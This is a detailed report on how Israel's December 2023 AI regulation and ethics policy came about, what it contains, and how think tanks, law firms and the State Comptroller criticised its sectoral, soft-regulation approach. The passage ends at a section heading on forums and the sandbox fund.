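# Reception and criticism of Israel's 2023 AI policy

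## What the policy proposed and who responded

In December 2023 Israel's innovation minister adopted the country's first policy on the regulation and ethics of artificial intelligence, a set of non-binding guidelines for regulators. The Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology wrote it with the economic law department of the Ministry of Justice. Under the policy, the regulators that already supervise each field remain responsible for rules on AI in the private sector and should prefer voluntary tools where they can. The European Union, by contrast, was then pursuing one law for AI in every field. The choice matters to much of the Israeli economy. High-tech contributes 18 per cent of GDP, nearly twice its share in the United States, according to Israel Innovation Authority figures cited in *Proactive caution*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

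Several terms recur in the debate. Sectoral regulation means rules that the regulator of one field, such as banking or health, makes for AI in that field. Horizontal legislation is a single law that covers AI in every field, such as the EU AI Act. Soft regulation means non-binding tools such as ethical principles, voluntary standards and self-regulation. A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under supervision and relaxed rules. Prohibited uses are those that a law bans outright because the risk to people is too high. General-purpose AI can do many tasks, so it doesn't belong to any single regulator's field. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

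The ministry defines AI broadly. Its definition, quoted in the State Comptroller of Israel's special report on national preparedness in AI, *ההיערכות הלאומית בתחום הבינה המלאכותית* (2024), covers a machine's ability to learn a human task and improve at it from data, examples and experience. More widely, it also covers all technological operations that draw information and insights from databases, which includes a good deal of ordinary data analysis.

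### From Decision 212 to adoption

The policy began as one item in a plan for the high-tech industry. On 1 August 2021, *Government Resolution No. 212* (2021), usually called Decision 212, put the innovation minister in charge of government policy on AI. The mandate covered regulation, data policy, ethics, civilian cooperation with other countries and the use of AI in the civil public sector. The minister was to take account of principles accepted abroad, such as those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. An inter-ministerial team had 180 days to make recommendations. The decision also set aside up to NIS 550 million for purposes that included research staff, a national supercomputing centre, language processing in Hebrew and Arabic, and a regulatory environment that would allow the field to develop.

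Fifteen months later Orit Farkash-Hacohen, then Israel's minister of innovation, science and technology, opened a draft to public comment. The ministry's draft, *מדיניות רגולציה ואתיקה בתחום הבינה המלאכותית בישראל* (2022) ("Policy on regulation and ethics in AI in Israel"), consists of a short statement of principles and a long professional annex on Israeli law, foreign approaches and the problems AI raises. In it, the ministry conceded that Israel, despite its standing in high-tech, had fallen well behind in government infrastructure and rules for AI, partly because it had never had an orderly AI policy.

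Sources give different dates for this draft. The minister's covering letter is dated 30 October 2022, and the institutes that answered the call use the same date. The official English summary of the final policy, *Responsible Innovation* (Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology, 2023), gives 17 November 2022. In the PDF edition, a footnote to the November date links to a news page on the ministry's English site whose address contains that date. The November date is therefore probably that of the English notice, and 30 October that of the draft itself.

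On 24 February 2023, Israel's new government issued Decision 173, *Reinforcement of the technological leadership of the State of Israel* (2023). The government noted that the inter-ministerial team had finished its work, and it ordered the innovation ministry to set up a "knowledge and coordination center" for AI, with legal support from the Ministry of Justice. Under the AI policy, which the minister adopted ten months later, this centre is to advise regulators and keep their rules consistent. The decision also added up to NIS 500 million for the AI programme in 2023–2026 and called for a fund to pay for technological experiments in government ministries.

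Sources also differ on the date of adoption. IAPP reports that the new minister, Ofir Akunis, endorsed the paper on 13 December 2023. The Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Israel's New AI Policy* dates the ministry's announcement to 17 December, as does DataGuidance's *Israel* bulletin, while another DataGuidance notice gives 18 December. The ministry's English summary gives only the month. These dates are compatible if Akunis approved the text on the 13th and the ministry published it four days later; the 18th may reflect a day's delay in recording it. According to the announcement, which the science news site Hayadan reprinted in *Israel adopts international principles for innovation and responsible use of artificial intelligence*, Akunis also planned to seek a government decision directing regulators to follow the policy, so at adoption it had a minister's approval but not yet the cabinet's.

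### The regulatory principles

The official English summary, Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology's *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets out six principles for regulators.

- **Sectoral regulation.** Each regulator decides whether its field needs AI rules at all, in the light of concrete needs and of the rules already in place. The ministry prefers this to horizontal legislation, but wants the results to fit one government policy.
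- **Consistency with foreign rules.** Israeli rules should match those of leading countries and international organisations as far as possible, so that companies meet fewer barriers when they trade across borders.
- **Risk-based rules.** The regulator weighs the risk of a technology in a particular use against its benefits and against whatever the company does to reduce the risk. Two uses of the same system may therefore face quite different demands. Regulators should also steer companies towards managing their own risks.
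- **Gradual development.** Rules should grow in steps as the technology changes, with pilots and regulatory sandboxes to test them.
- **Soft regulation.** Regulators should favour ethical principles, standards, voluntary recommendations and self-regulation, with or without supervision, "when possible". This is a preference, and a regulator that has binding powers keeps them.
- **Consultation.** Regulators should work with industry (small firms above all), academics, civil society and the public.

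The second principle is hard to reconcile with the first and the fifth. If the leading countries pass binding laws that apply across sectors, a regulator cannot easily match them with voluntary rules for one field. Several critics based their arguments on this problem.

Regulators are to apply the principles to seven problems: discrimination, human oversight, explainability, disclosure that AI is in use, safety and reliability, accountability, and privacy. The ministry calls them "challenges" because it wants regulators to consider benefits as well as risks. On human oversight, for instance, it accepts that errors may go unnoticed when no person checks a system's decisions, but it says that requiring human involvement is sometimes impossible or undesirable because much of AI's value lies in automation. On explainability, the ability to give understandable reasons for a system's decision,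 it weighs public trust against technical difficulty, cost and trade secrets.

### Ethical principles, scope and further steps

The policy also contains six ethical principles, which the ministry adapted from the OECD's. They concern:

1. growth, sustainable development and Israeli leadership in innovation;
2. respect for fundamental rights and the public interest;
3. equality and non-discrimination;
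4. transparency and explainability;
5. reliability, security and safety;
6. accountability.

The Israel Tech Policy Institute remarks that some of the policy's principles, particularly the first, read more like goals than ethical principles. The ministry states that the principles are not legally binding on regulators or organisations and should not be used to interpret the law, which discourages their use in court as a guide to what existing statutes require.

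The policy applies only to the private sector. The ministry notes that parts of it would also suit public bodies, but it left government use of AI to a separate policy, and critics objected to this omission. The ministry also left open whether a general law is needed. Under the policy, the need for horizontal legislation "should be assessed periodically" as experience accumulates and problems common to several fields emerge. The English summary sets no interval for this review and no test for deciding when such a law is necessary.

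Beyond the principles and the coordination centre, the ministry recommended that regulators immediately map how the companies they supervise use AI. It proposed one forum for regulators and another for industry, academia and civil society. It also recommended that Israel take an active part in drawing up international standards, and proposed a shared risk management tool that would give regulators and companies a common vocabulary.

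### The ministry's reasons for a light touch

In the 2022 draft, the ministry argued against horizontal legislation "at this stage" because many other countries were also holding back and the technology was still young. It added that its position might change as the field matured. The December 2023 policy gave a fuller argument, which Ravia and Hammer (2023) summarize in *Israel Publishes AI Regulatory Policy Document*, a law-firm note on the Hebrew text. They list AI's many uses, the limited understanding of its effects and the speed of technical change. A single statute would have to suit both credit scoring and medical imaging, and might be out of date soon after it passed.

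The ministry also pointed out that contract, tort, consumer protection and privacy law already apply to AI, as do the special rules for medical diagnosis, vehicle safety, banking and insurance. On this view, new rules are needed only where existing law does not address the effects of a technology or leads to a bad result.

In the announcement that Hayadan reprinted, Meir Levin, the deputy attorney general for economic law, said the government would move gradually and in step with other countries to avoid barriers that could keep new products and services from the Israeli public or limit Israeli industry. A year earlier, Farkash-Hacohen had similarly described a balance between protecting individuals and keeping a supportive environment for high-tech and research. The ministry calls this balance "responsible innovation", and its 2023 policy treats innovation and ethics as goals that support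 each other.

### Who responded

The most detailed criticism addresses the 2022 draft. On 24 December 2022, four researchers sent the ministries an opinion from the Israel Democracy Institute, an independent research centre in Jerusalem, titled *חוות דעת בעניין מסמך עקרונות מדיניות, רגולציה ואתיקה בתחום הבינה המלאכותית*. Shwartz Altshuler, Cahane and colleagues (2022) praised the professional work but argued that AI needs binding legislation. The Tachlith Institute, a policy institute, answered the same call for comments jointly with the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center at the Hebrew University. They called the decision against an economy-wide law "rational and understandable" and asked for a national regulator with authority over the sectoral ones. In a separate commentary on the draft, Amir Cahane agreed that it was too early for an Israeli AI act, but faulted the ministry for doing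 nothing to prepare one. At Tel Aviv University's *Policy, Regulation and Ethics* (2022) event on 27 December 2022, people from government, industry and academia discussed the draft.

The three texts are connected through Cahane, who wrote the commentary and co-signed the Israel Democracy Institute's opinion. Cahane's author page also lists a research fellowship at the Federmann Center, which co-signed the Tachlith response. Agreement among the texts therefore carries less weight than agreement among three independent judgments would. On the largest question, however, the Israel Democracy Institute's researchers wanted legislation, while Tachlith and the Federmann Center thought an economy-wide law would cost local industry too much.

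Reactions to the 2023 policy itself are mostly shorter. The Israel Tech Policy Institute, a think tank, published a primer soon after adoption that accepts the flexible framework for a time of rapid change but not as a long-term approach. Law firms also sent notes to their clients, including AYR's *A final version has been published of the Israeli Government's document* (2023), dated 20 December, and a note by Ravia and Hammer dated 28 December. Barnea Jaffa Lande's *Israel* summary calls the policy a significant step. These notes mainly describe the text, and Ravia and Hammer take no position on it.

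The State Comptroller, who audits the government, published a report on AI preparedness in November 2024. The audit ran from June 2023 to March 2024, starting before the policy was adopted and ending after. It covered the whole national AI effort, including regulation. The Institute for National Security Studies, a research institute in Tel Aviv, also took part in the debate, as did people close to the high-tech industry.

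### What changed after the consultation

The following comparison is between the principles in the 2022 draft and the ministry's official English summary of the 2023 policy, whose full text is in Hebrew. The main design did not change after the consultation. The seven problems, the six regulatory principles and the headings of the six ethical principles are the same. The final version still covers only the private sector and still rejects a horizontal law for the time being. It does not list prohibited uses, although Cahane and the Israel Democracy Institute's researchers had both criticised that omission. AYR's note describes the result as the draft's principles "with concrete and important additions".

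The 2023 policy makes periodic reassessment of the ministry's position on horizontal legislation part of the first regulatory principle. In the draft, the ministry had said only that this position might change. The final policy also gives the coordination centre more tasks, including monitoring how the policy is carried out, and a steering committee of senior officials from seven ministries and agencies. The centre's role is still advisory, so the objection from Tachlith and the Federmann Center, which had asked for binding powers, also applies to the final text. The risk management tool became somewhat less prominent. It had been the first action item in the draft, with its own inter-ministerial team, but the 2023 policy lists it last among the recommendations, as a task for the centre.

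The ethical principles changed in detail between the 2022 draft and the 2023 policy. In the draft, the ministry wrote only that developers and users of AI should take into account the need to inform people and explain decisions. The 2023 version specifies that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, learn when one helps to make a decision about them, and receive an explanation they can understand. It limits all three to "appropriate cases" and adds intellectual property to the factors that may weigh against disclosure. The equality principle now adds that AI can also promote equality. The draft's standard of no "unreasonable" safety risk is missing from the English summary of the 2023 policy, but this is probably an accident of summarising, since the standard appears in the ministry's announcement.

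Two further additions relate to points that Tachlith and the Federmann Center had raised. They had complained that the draft gave no special attention to vulnerable groups such as minors. The 2023 summary mentions vulnerable groups, but only where it describes the problem of undisclosed AI, and its principles add no protection for them. Tachlith and the Federmann Center had also warned that general-purpose AI would fall into gaps between the sectoral regulators' responsibilities. On this point, the ministry promised "future work" on frontier AI and on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build other products. The release of ChatGPT a month after the draft may explain that promise as well as the comments do. The State Comptroller notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months.

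## Voluntary rules for industry: support and objections

### The case for soft regulation

IAPP makes the fullest published case for the soft regulation in the 2023 policy, explaining the government's reasoning with some sympathy. Because AI rules abroad are still developing, an Israeli AI act could soon differ from them, and Israeli companies would then have to comply with both the act and the law of each country they sell to. High-tech accounts for half of Israel's exports, so the extra burden would fall on much of the country's foreign trade. IAPP calls the resulting policy "adaptable, considerate and not excessively daunting".

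Start-ups stand to gain most from this approach, since the work of studying a law and documenting compliance does not shrink in proportion to a firm's size. According to Cahane's summary of the 2022 draft, the ministry also saw soft regulation as a way to encourage companies to develop and adopt AI.

The Israel Tech Policy Institute accepted the 2023 policy's flexible framework for the time being, but attributed the choice partly to Israeli governments' difficulty in passing innovative laws quickly. They had been amending the Protection of Privacy Law piecemeal since 2011 without a full reform. A general AI law might have met the same delays, while guidelines needed only a minister's approval. The institute warned that the soft approach needs funding, expertise and positive incentives for companies.

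IAPP expected Israeli AI companies to adopt responsible practices mainly because foreign clients would demand them by contract, and it thought the government's policy would have "only a marginal impact". If that is right, soft regulation makes little difference to exporters. Companies that sell only in Israel have no foreign clients, so IAPP's prediction gives no reason to expect them to act responsibly.

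### How the industry responded

There is little published reaction from companies and high-tech associations, so it is hard to say how far the industry backed the policy. Law firms' client updates do not show support, since they summarise the policy without endorsing it. Barnea Jaffa Lande did call it a significant step, but towards helping the public sector cope with AI. The firm also wrote that companies "will have to act according to" ethical principles, which overstates the policy because its principles are voluntary.

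Officials who work closely with the industry have spoken more freely. JNS's *Israel needs to remain in the forefront of the AI race* (2025) reports on a December 2025 conference in Tel Aviv, where Dror Bin, who heads the Israel Innovation Authority, said that "in many places, regulation is actually slowing down AI". Bin also wanted rules that protect people. The authority is a government agency that invests about $500 million a year in companies, so his is an official's view, though one close to the industry's interests. According to JNS, the challenges for Israeli AI identified at the conference included too few regulatory sandboxes and a need for responsible regulation. Neither is a request for fewer rules, and the article does not mention the 2023 policy.

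### What critics accepted

Several critics of the 2022 draft agreed with part of the ministry's case. The Tachlith Institute and the Federmann Center called the decision against an economy-wide law rational and thought it worthwhile "on the whole" to avoid over-regulation. They would make exceptions where AI has an immediate and significant effect on human rights, and where a delay would let a harmful practice become so common that later rules could hardly change it. Their example of the second was social media, where American law gave platforms broad immunity early on and legislators are now struggling to limit their power.

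They also questioned whether start-ups should get the lightest treatment. They observed that small companies often make no voluntary commitment to human rights, such as the one in the United Nations' guiding principles for business. Stricter rules would therefore make the most difference among small companies, which soft regulation is meant to spare.

Cahane also thought an Israeli AI law premature, but noted that the government had commissioned the draft policy well after the EU first proposed the AI Act, when other countries were already writing laws. Cahane wanted the ministry to use its regulatory experiments and its work in international forums to prepare an Israeli law. The periodic reassessment that the ministry promised in 2023 only partly addresses this, because it does not have to produce a draft law.

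### The argument from commercial incentives

The most developed objection to voluntary rules is in the Israel Democracy Institute's opinion of 24 December 2022, which also addressed the draft. Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues wrote that a voluntary code could be a fig leaf, because the state would admit that there is a problem but create no supervision or legal liability to deal with it.

The researchers argue that a developer may well follow the principle of reliability and safety without compulsion, because it has a commercial interest in a stable and reliable product. Other principles can conflict with profit. The researchers imagine a company whose credit-scoring system is a "black box", meaning that outsiders cannot see how it reaches its results. Such a company might neglect the principle of equality and discriminate between customers by characteristics that it has no right to consider.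 They do not give a motive, but a plausible one is that ignoring those characteristics would cost the company money if they help to predict who will repay a loan. A rejected customer is also unlikely to find out.

The ministry could reply that banking and consumer law already apply to lenders. That is a fair answer to the extent that the discrimination is unlawful, but a ban does little to help customers detect it when they cannot tell why a lender refused them. Voluntary rules would not require the lender to test its system or explain the results. The EU, by comparison, classes some credit scoring as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, and so attaches specific duties to it.

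The second example concerns differences between companies. In 2020 several large technology firms stopped selling facial recognition to the police or left the business. (The opinion names Apple, Microsoft and IBM, but the news reports it cites are about IBM, Microsoft and Amazon.) Clearview AI, a smaller company that depends on the technology, carried on, and BuzzFeed News reported in August 2021 that police in at least 24 countries had used its product. The large firms could afford to give up facial recognition because they had many other products. The technology stayed on the market, and their restraint left more of the demand to Clearview. This example is stronger than the first because it actually happened, although the buyers were public bodies, which the Israeli policy does not cover.

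Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues added that companies are free to interpret ethical principles or ignore them. They feared "ethics washing", in which an industry encourages lofty discussion of ethics to delay effective regulation. The objection still applies to the 2023 policy, which keeps the preference for soft tools.

*Nascent regulatory sandbox frameworks for AI in Israel* (Cahane and Sierra, 2025) describes the country's AI regulation as developing slowly and mostly through policy papers. This is consistent with the fear that regulation would be delayed, but it does not prove the cause, which might be talk of ethics or the slow lawmaking that the Israel Tech Policy Institute described.

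### Sandboxes without duties to relax

The ministry relies on regulatory sandboxes to learn about AI before it settles on rules. Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues argued that a sandbox benefits a company by relieving it of legal duties, so without binding duties the company has little reason to accept a regulator's supervision. The ministry kept both sandboxes and soft regulation in the 2023 policy, which leaves this difficulty unresolved.

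Three years later, Cahane, who had co-signed the institute's opinion, and Sierra found that Israel had no AI-specific rules from which a sandbox could exempt anyone. Of the schemes they examined, only the one for autonomous vehicles was in operation, and its history fits the institute's reasoning. Israeli traffic regulations required drivers to keep control of the steering wheel and allowed registration only of vehicles that met international standards, which did not exist for autonomous vehicles. A 2022 amendment to the Traffic Ordinance let the authorities waive such requirements for trials. Permit holders must run a staffed control centre, meet cybersecurity standards and report safety incidents. Permits last three years and can be extended to a total of nine. An autonomous bus in the northern city of Nahariya later received a permit for a regular route on a public road.

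The same case also shows that a sandbox does not need a general AI law behind it, which limits the objection. The duties that made this sandbox worth joining came from ordinary traffic law. Similarly, a 2021 bill, which the Knesset had not passed when Cahane and Sierra wrote, would give financial technology companies temporary relief from licensing. It also has a track for companies that need no licence but want a regulator's guidance, which suggests that relief is not the only attraction. The institute's objection is strongest for AI products in fields with few existing rules, where regulators can offer neither relief nor a licence.

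For such fields, the 2023 policy mentions "reverse sandboxes", in which a regulator adds temporary constraints to a new technology and studies the results before making permanent rules. Cahane and Sierra think these could help Israeli regulators prevent harm as well as ease burdens. But a company that joins one takes on new duties, so few will join unless they expect something in return or a regulator can require them to.

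### Exports, the "backyard" and the EU market

Supporters and critics agree that Israeli rules should fit foreign ones. For supporters, this is a reason to wait while international standards settle.

Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues answered that exporters will have to meet foreign standards anyway, and that these are usually higher than Israel's. The people harmed by weak Israeli rules are therefore Israelis who use systems built for the local market. The researchers thought that Israelis deserve no less protection than foreign customers. They also warned that low standards could attract the wrong kind of innovation and turn Israel into a technological "backyard", where companies develop and test systems that foreign law forbids. They did not think national rules had to be identical to prevent this, but they said Israel should adopt at least the prohibitions in the European proposal.

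The researchers supported their backyard warning with evidence from other fields. They cited a 2022 study by Yom-Tov and Ofran, which found that new data protection laws in the EU and California were associated with a move of clinical trials to countries with fewer protections. They also cited the binary options industry, which sold risky financial bets from Israel to investors overseas until the Knesset made the business a crime. The study did not prove that the laws caused the move, and the victims of the binary options industry were foreigners. Both examples make the warning plausible, but neither involves AI, and the researchers named no company that had moved AI tests to Israel. A later draft strategy, the Israel Innovation Authority's *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026), proposes to make Israel a "global validation hub" for AI applications,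 partly through sectoral sandboxes. Whether such a hub becomes a backyard depends on how well trial participants are protected.

Tachlith and the Federmann Center, by contrast, argued that businesses in countries that prepare early for European requirements will enter the EU market from a better position, and they wanted a national regulator to lead that preparation. They compared AI with data protection, where the EU's recognition of a country's law makes it easier for companies there to receive personal data from Europe. The comparison is loose because the AI Act places duties directly on companies that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, so a matching Israeli law would not by itself give an Israeli product access to that market. Such a law could still give companies practice in tasks the EU requires, such as human supervision, quality control and record-keeping.

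All three positions depend partly on when the European duties begin, and the EU has now postponed the most demanding ones. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* (2026), a law-firm note, dates the amending regulation to 24 July 2026 and its entry into force to 27 July. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* statement. Member states also have until August 2027 to set up their own AI sandboxes. The bans were not postponed. Eight have been in force since February 2025, and a ninth, on AI that generates child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, takes effect in December 2026.

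The delay supports the ministry's caution about timing. If Israel had copied the European proposal and its original dates, Israeli companies might now have duties at home that their European competitors do not yet face. The delay is weaker support for having no law at all, since the EU has kept most of the high-risk rules. Raposo (2026), who considers the AI Act excessive, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly buy time.

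The Israel Democracy Institute's argument holds for some types of AI but not yet for others. Israelis already have less protection than Europeans against the uses of AI that the EU bans, as the institute's researchers predicted. The AI Act's rules on credit scoring, however, do not apply until December 2027, so they do not yet give a borrower in Paris more protection than one in Tel Aviv. Tachlith's argument is somewhat less urgent now that Israeli exporters of stand-alone high-risk systems have sixteen more months to prepare.

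### A general law alongside sectoral rules

Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues recommended keeping sectoral regulation and adding a horizontal law that would cover every business and every use of AI. Such a law could, for instance, require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine and to disclose how automated systems reach decisions about consumers. Sectoral rules would deal with the problems of each field, which its own regulator understands best. The researchers expected sectoral rules alone to result in contradictions between regulators, uses of AI that no regulator covers, and lasting differences in technical knowledge between authorities.

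Their examples of sectoral rules came from employment. New York City requires independent bias audits of automated tools that employers use to hire or promote people, and Illinois requires employers to tell applicants when AI assesses their video interviews. Both are binding laws, so sectoral regulation need not be soft. Someone can accept the ministry's case against one general law and still reject its preference for voluntary tools. The 2023 policy leaves room for binding sectoral rules but treats them as the second choice.

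The researchers accepted soft regulation as a temporary measure but wanted the government to draft legislation in the meantime, since otherwise market forces and court decisions would settle the rules. They wrote that even if the time was not right for a general AI law, the Ministry of Justice should set a timetable for updating the laws on copyright, privacy, evidence and government procurement. Cahane took a similar position on timing, as did the Israel Tech Policy Institute, which wanted Israel to pursue legislation as other leading economies did.

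### Flexibility without a strategy

A policy of following the leading countries is harder to apply when those countries disagree. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, more than 60 countries signed a declaration on ethical and responsible AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. Israel did not sign either, according to *Israel's AI dilemma* by Idit Zamir-Yaffe, who heads AI at the RISE Israel Institute. Zamir-Yaffe accepted that the decision fitted Israel's habit of regulating high-tech lightly, but suspected that the government was simply following the United States. The article quotes no Israeli explanation for the decision.

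Zamir-Yaffe was more concerned that Israel lacked a national strategy for chips, computing, data, research and skilled workers. The article, which does not mention the 2023 policy by name, argues that without a clear framework Israeli companies could become less competitive and public bodies could adopt AI more slowly. It also argues that Israel should study foreign regulatory models, then choose its own as part of a national strategy. As evidence, Zamir-Yaffe cited Israel's fall from fifth to ninth in the Tortoise Global AI Index, which ranks countries, and blamed the fall mainly on low scores for government strategy.

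According to the Israel Innovation Authority, Israel has since risen to seventh place overall in the 2025 ranking, and its position for government strategy improved from 47th in 2023 to 32nd in 2024 and 14th in 2025. The authority attributes the rise partly to public investment and to a new AI directorate in the Prime Minister's Office. In June 2026 the government approved a national AI programme, as reported in Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026), and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu launched it in August. A written strategy meets only part of Zamir-Yaffe's objection, however. After the launch, The Jerusalem Post's analysis *From supercomputers to quantum tech, Israel's AI strategy remains fragmented* raised doubts about the programme's budget and infrastructure.

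## Coordination between regulators and what was carried out

A bank, a hospital and an insurer may use similar AI systems but answer to different regulators. To keep the rules consistent, the 2023 policy relies on the coordination centre in the innovation ministry. The centre is to advise regulators, run the regulators' forum and the public forum, and promote cooperation with other countries. Each regulator is to map the uses of AI in its field.

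The centre also has a steering committee, which the Israel Tech Policy Institute says should widen its perspective and strengthen its influence. The director general of the innovation ministry chairs the committee. The other members are the centre's director, the deputy attorney general for economic law, the budget commissioner at the Ministry of Finance, and the heads of the Regulatory Authority, the Privacy Protection Authority, the National Digital Directorate and the Innovation Authority. Banking, health and insurance regulators will write many of the AI rules, but they have no seats on the committee and meet only in the forum.

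None of these bodies can overrule a regulator. If the banking and insurance regulators disagreed about how much explanation a rejected customer deserves, the centre could point out the difference and suggest a common answer, but either regulator could decline it.

### The objection to an advisory centre

Elad Gil and Tal Mimran, who wrote the Tachlith Institute and Federmann Center's response to the 2022 draft, thought this arrangement was too weak. They described the regulatory principles as a menu from which each regulator could choose. One might give most weight to soft regulation, and another to matching European rules. They found it hard to imagine that a body that could only offer advice and information would have "teeth" when each regulator sees only its own field. They predicted that some uses of AI, especially general-purpose systems, would be regulated too little, and that others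 would face overlapping or conflicting rules.

Gil and Mimran were also concerned about how existing law would be applied. The ministry counts on general laws to cover much of what AI does, but they argued that without one body that looks at the whole economy, officials in different fields may read the same law in different ways. For example, they argued, AI will change jobs and create new safety risks in finance, medicine and education, and similar questions of employment law, workplace safety and liability will come up in each.

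The objection still applies to the 2023 policy, but it was a forecast, and Gil and Mimran gave no example of two Israeli regulators in conflict over AI. Regulators' responsibilities can still overlap. In spring 2025 the Privacy Protection Authority published draft guidelines on applying privacy law to AI. According to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, they cover transparency, consent, data security and web scraping, the automatic collection of data from websites. A bank that uses AI on personal data must therefore satisfy both the privacy authority and the banking regulator. Their demands need not conflict, and the privacy authority's seat on the steering committee may help prevent conflict.

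### A regulator above the regulators

Gil and Mimran proposed replacing the centre with a national regulator. Sectoral regulators would keep making rules for their own fields. The national regulator would set binding policy for uses of AI that span industries, issue guidelines to the sectoral regulators and settle how existing law applies. Anyone who felt harmed by a sectoral regulator's decision on regulatory policy could ask the national regulator for a binding review. Gil and Mimran called this a middle course between an economy-wide law and purely sectoral regulation.

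They took the model from a 2018 draft law on cyber defence, which would have placed a national body over the sectoral regulators in a similar way. They accepted that cyber defence and AI differ in substance, but thought both need a single national policy with some freedom for each field. The precedent is weak because a draft law offers wording for such powers but no evidence of how well they work.

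The ministry's main argument for sectoral regulation was that each field has its own problems and its regulator understands them best. This argument counts against allowing appeals to the national regulator. If the Ministry of Health required a company to test its diagnostic software on Israeli patients and the company appealed, the national regulator would have to review a medical judgment with less medical knowledge than the officials who made it. Gil and Mimran limited appeals to regulatory policy, but how much testing a product needs is a question of both policy and medicine. Appeals would also take time, and companies could use them to weaken strict rules.

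The case is stronger for letting one body interpret laws that apply in every field. Banks and insurers, for example, face much the same legal question about whether they must tell customers that an AI system rejected them, and knowledge of either field does little to answer it. A national body could settle such questions and leave technical standards to the sectoral regulators. But even this narrower power would probably require a law, and passing one could take years, judging by the Israel Tech Policy Institute's account of slow reform.

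### The Crootof and Ard method

Gil and Mimran's second recommendation, which needs no new powers, was that every regulator use a three-stage method that the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* in 2021. Crootof and Ard start from whatever a new technology makes uncertain in existing law, rather than assuming that new technology always requires new law.

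In the first stage, officials identify the type of uncertainty. Gil and Mimran's example is a clinic that installs an AI-based machine to analyse patients' scans and data faster and more accurately. Application uncertainty arises if it is unclear whether the rules on medical devices cover the machine. Normative uncertainty arises if the rules do cover it but may defeat their own purpose. For instance, a rule that requires new approval after every change might suit a scanner but hold back safety improvements to software that developers update every week. Institutional uncertainty concerns whether the Ministry of Health, the Privacy Protection Authority and other bodies have the expertise and legal authority to answer those questions.

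In the second stage, officials choose an initial response, usually before they have all the facts. By default, they permit the technology under existing rules while they learn more about the harm it may do to others. If they already know of a significant risk, they may restrict or ban the technology at once. In the third stage, they choose a full response, which may be to extend existing law to the technology, write new rules or create a new regulatory regime. For the clinic, that might mean applying the device rules as they stand, adding a rule on software updates or giving a new body responsibility for medical AI.

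Gil and Mimran wanted the Ministry of Justice's legal counsel and legislation department to guide the rest of the government in using the method. Their proposal fits the 2023 policy's reliance on existing law. If every regulator answered the same questions, disagreements would be easier to see. But regulators could still reach different answers, particularly in the second stage, where they decide how much risk to accept, so someone would need the authority to choose between their answers.

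### Staffing, funding and the Comptroller's audit

In the first months after adoption, the centre had little capacity even to advise. The Israel Tech Policy Institute found that the centre's staffing was "in its infancy" and that the government had not yet allocated the necessary money. On 22 December 2023 the government exempted the post of head of a new AI division from the usual civil service tender. The institute took this as a sign of the post's seniority, but noted that it also allowed a political appointment.

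In the November 2024 report, the State Comptroller commended the innovation ministry for setting up the centre and for involving various bodies in its work on the principles. The main finding on regulation was that the government had still not approved those principles when the audit ended in March 2024. The innovation minister has no authority over regulators in other ministries, so a government decision would have given the principles more weight with them.

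The Comptroller also wrote that Israel lagged behind the EU, which had already passed its AI law. The report recommended that the innovation and justice ministries update the principles to reflect new technology and an international AI treaty that Israel had signed, and submit them to the government. It also recommended that the ministries consider whether Israel needs a law like the EU's or sectoral regulation based on concrete risks, an approach the Comptroller associated with the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

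Most of the official reply concerned the wider AI programme. The Comptroller had found that Israel lacked a long-term AI strategy and had used only about NIS 220 million of the first NIS 550 million. In a response quoted in Calcalist's *Comptroller flags gaps in Israel's national AI program*, TELEM, the forum of public bodies that ran the programme, complained that the Comptroller's conclusions did not reflect its work and that Israel consistently ranks in the top ten. The innovation ministry listed regulation and ethics policies among its achievements and promised to submit a long-term national plan in the coming months. Neither statement gave a date for submitting the principles.

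The ministry had been clearer about its role in March 2024. According to the State Comptroller's full Hebrew report, the ministry told the auditors that it was promoting only the areas the government had assigned to it, including ethics and regulation. In that reply, the ministry accepted responsibility for regulation but did not explain why the principles were still waiting for approval.

The full report also indirectly supports Gil and Mimran's doubts about voluntary coordination. In 2022 an inter-ministerial team drew up a national AI programme, separate from the policy on regulation. The Innovation Authority told the auditors that the draft never became binding, partly because the team's members disagreed about goals, methods and budgets. The Ministry of Finance said it was not familiar with the programme, although the innovation ministry's former director general said the then finance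 minister had seen it. These disputes were about money and responsibilities rather than the meaning of a law, but the coordination centre relies on similar cooperation, and both the Innovation Authority and the finance ministry sit on its steering committee.

### What the international rankings counted

The policy's unclear status may also have affected Israel's international rankings. In *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee* (2025), Ariel Sobelman and Michael Genkin of the Institute for National Security Studies examined why Israel rose in two AI rankings in 2024, Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index and Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool.

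Sobelman and Genkin separated scores based on outside data, such as World Bank figures, from scores based on the index makers' own research. Israel's scores on outside data had stayed stable, so the improvement came from the index makers' research. Sobelman and Genkin concluded that both organisations had mistaken the ministries' policy principles for a formally adopted national policy, and that this error fully explained the rise. Tortoise Media, whose index showed Israel falling, had not made this mistake and gave policy documents less weight.

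They were right that the government as a whole had not approved the document, but counting it was not clearly a mistake. The innovation minister had adopted it under the mandate from Decision 212, and an index could reasonably count a policy adopted that way unless its rules required approval by the full government. The document also may not explain the whole rise. Tortoise, which had not counted it, also ranked Israel higher for government strategy that year, so something else may have improved Israel's scores.

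Sobelman and Genkin argued more broadly that governments can raise their rankings by publishing policies they never carry out. They were responding to the Nagel Committee, which the government had appointed to plan faster AI development. The committee wanted Israel to climb about ten places in the Oxford index, but Israel passed that target before the committee finished its work.

### The forums and the sandbox fund

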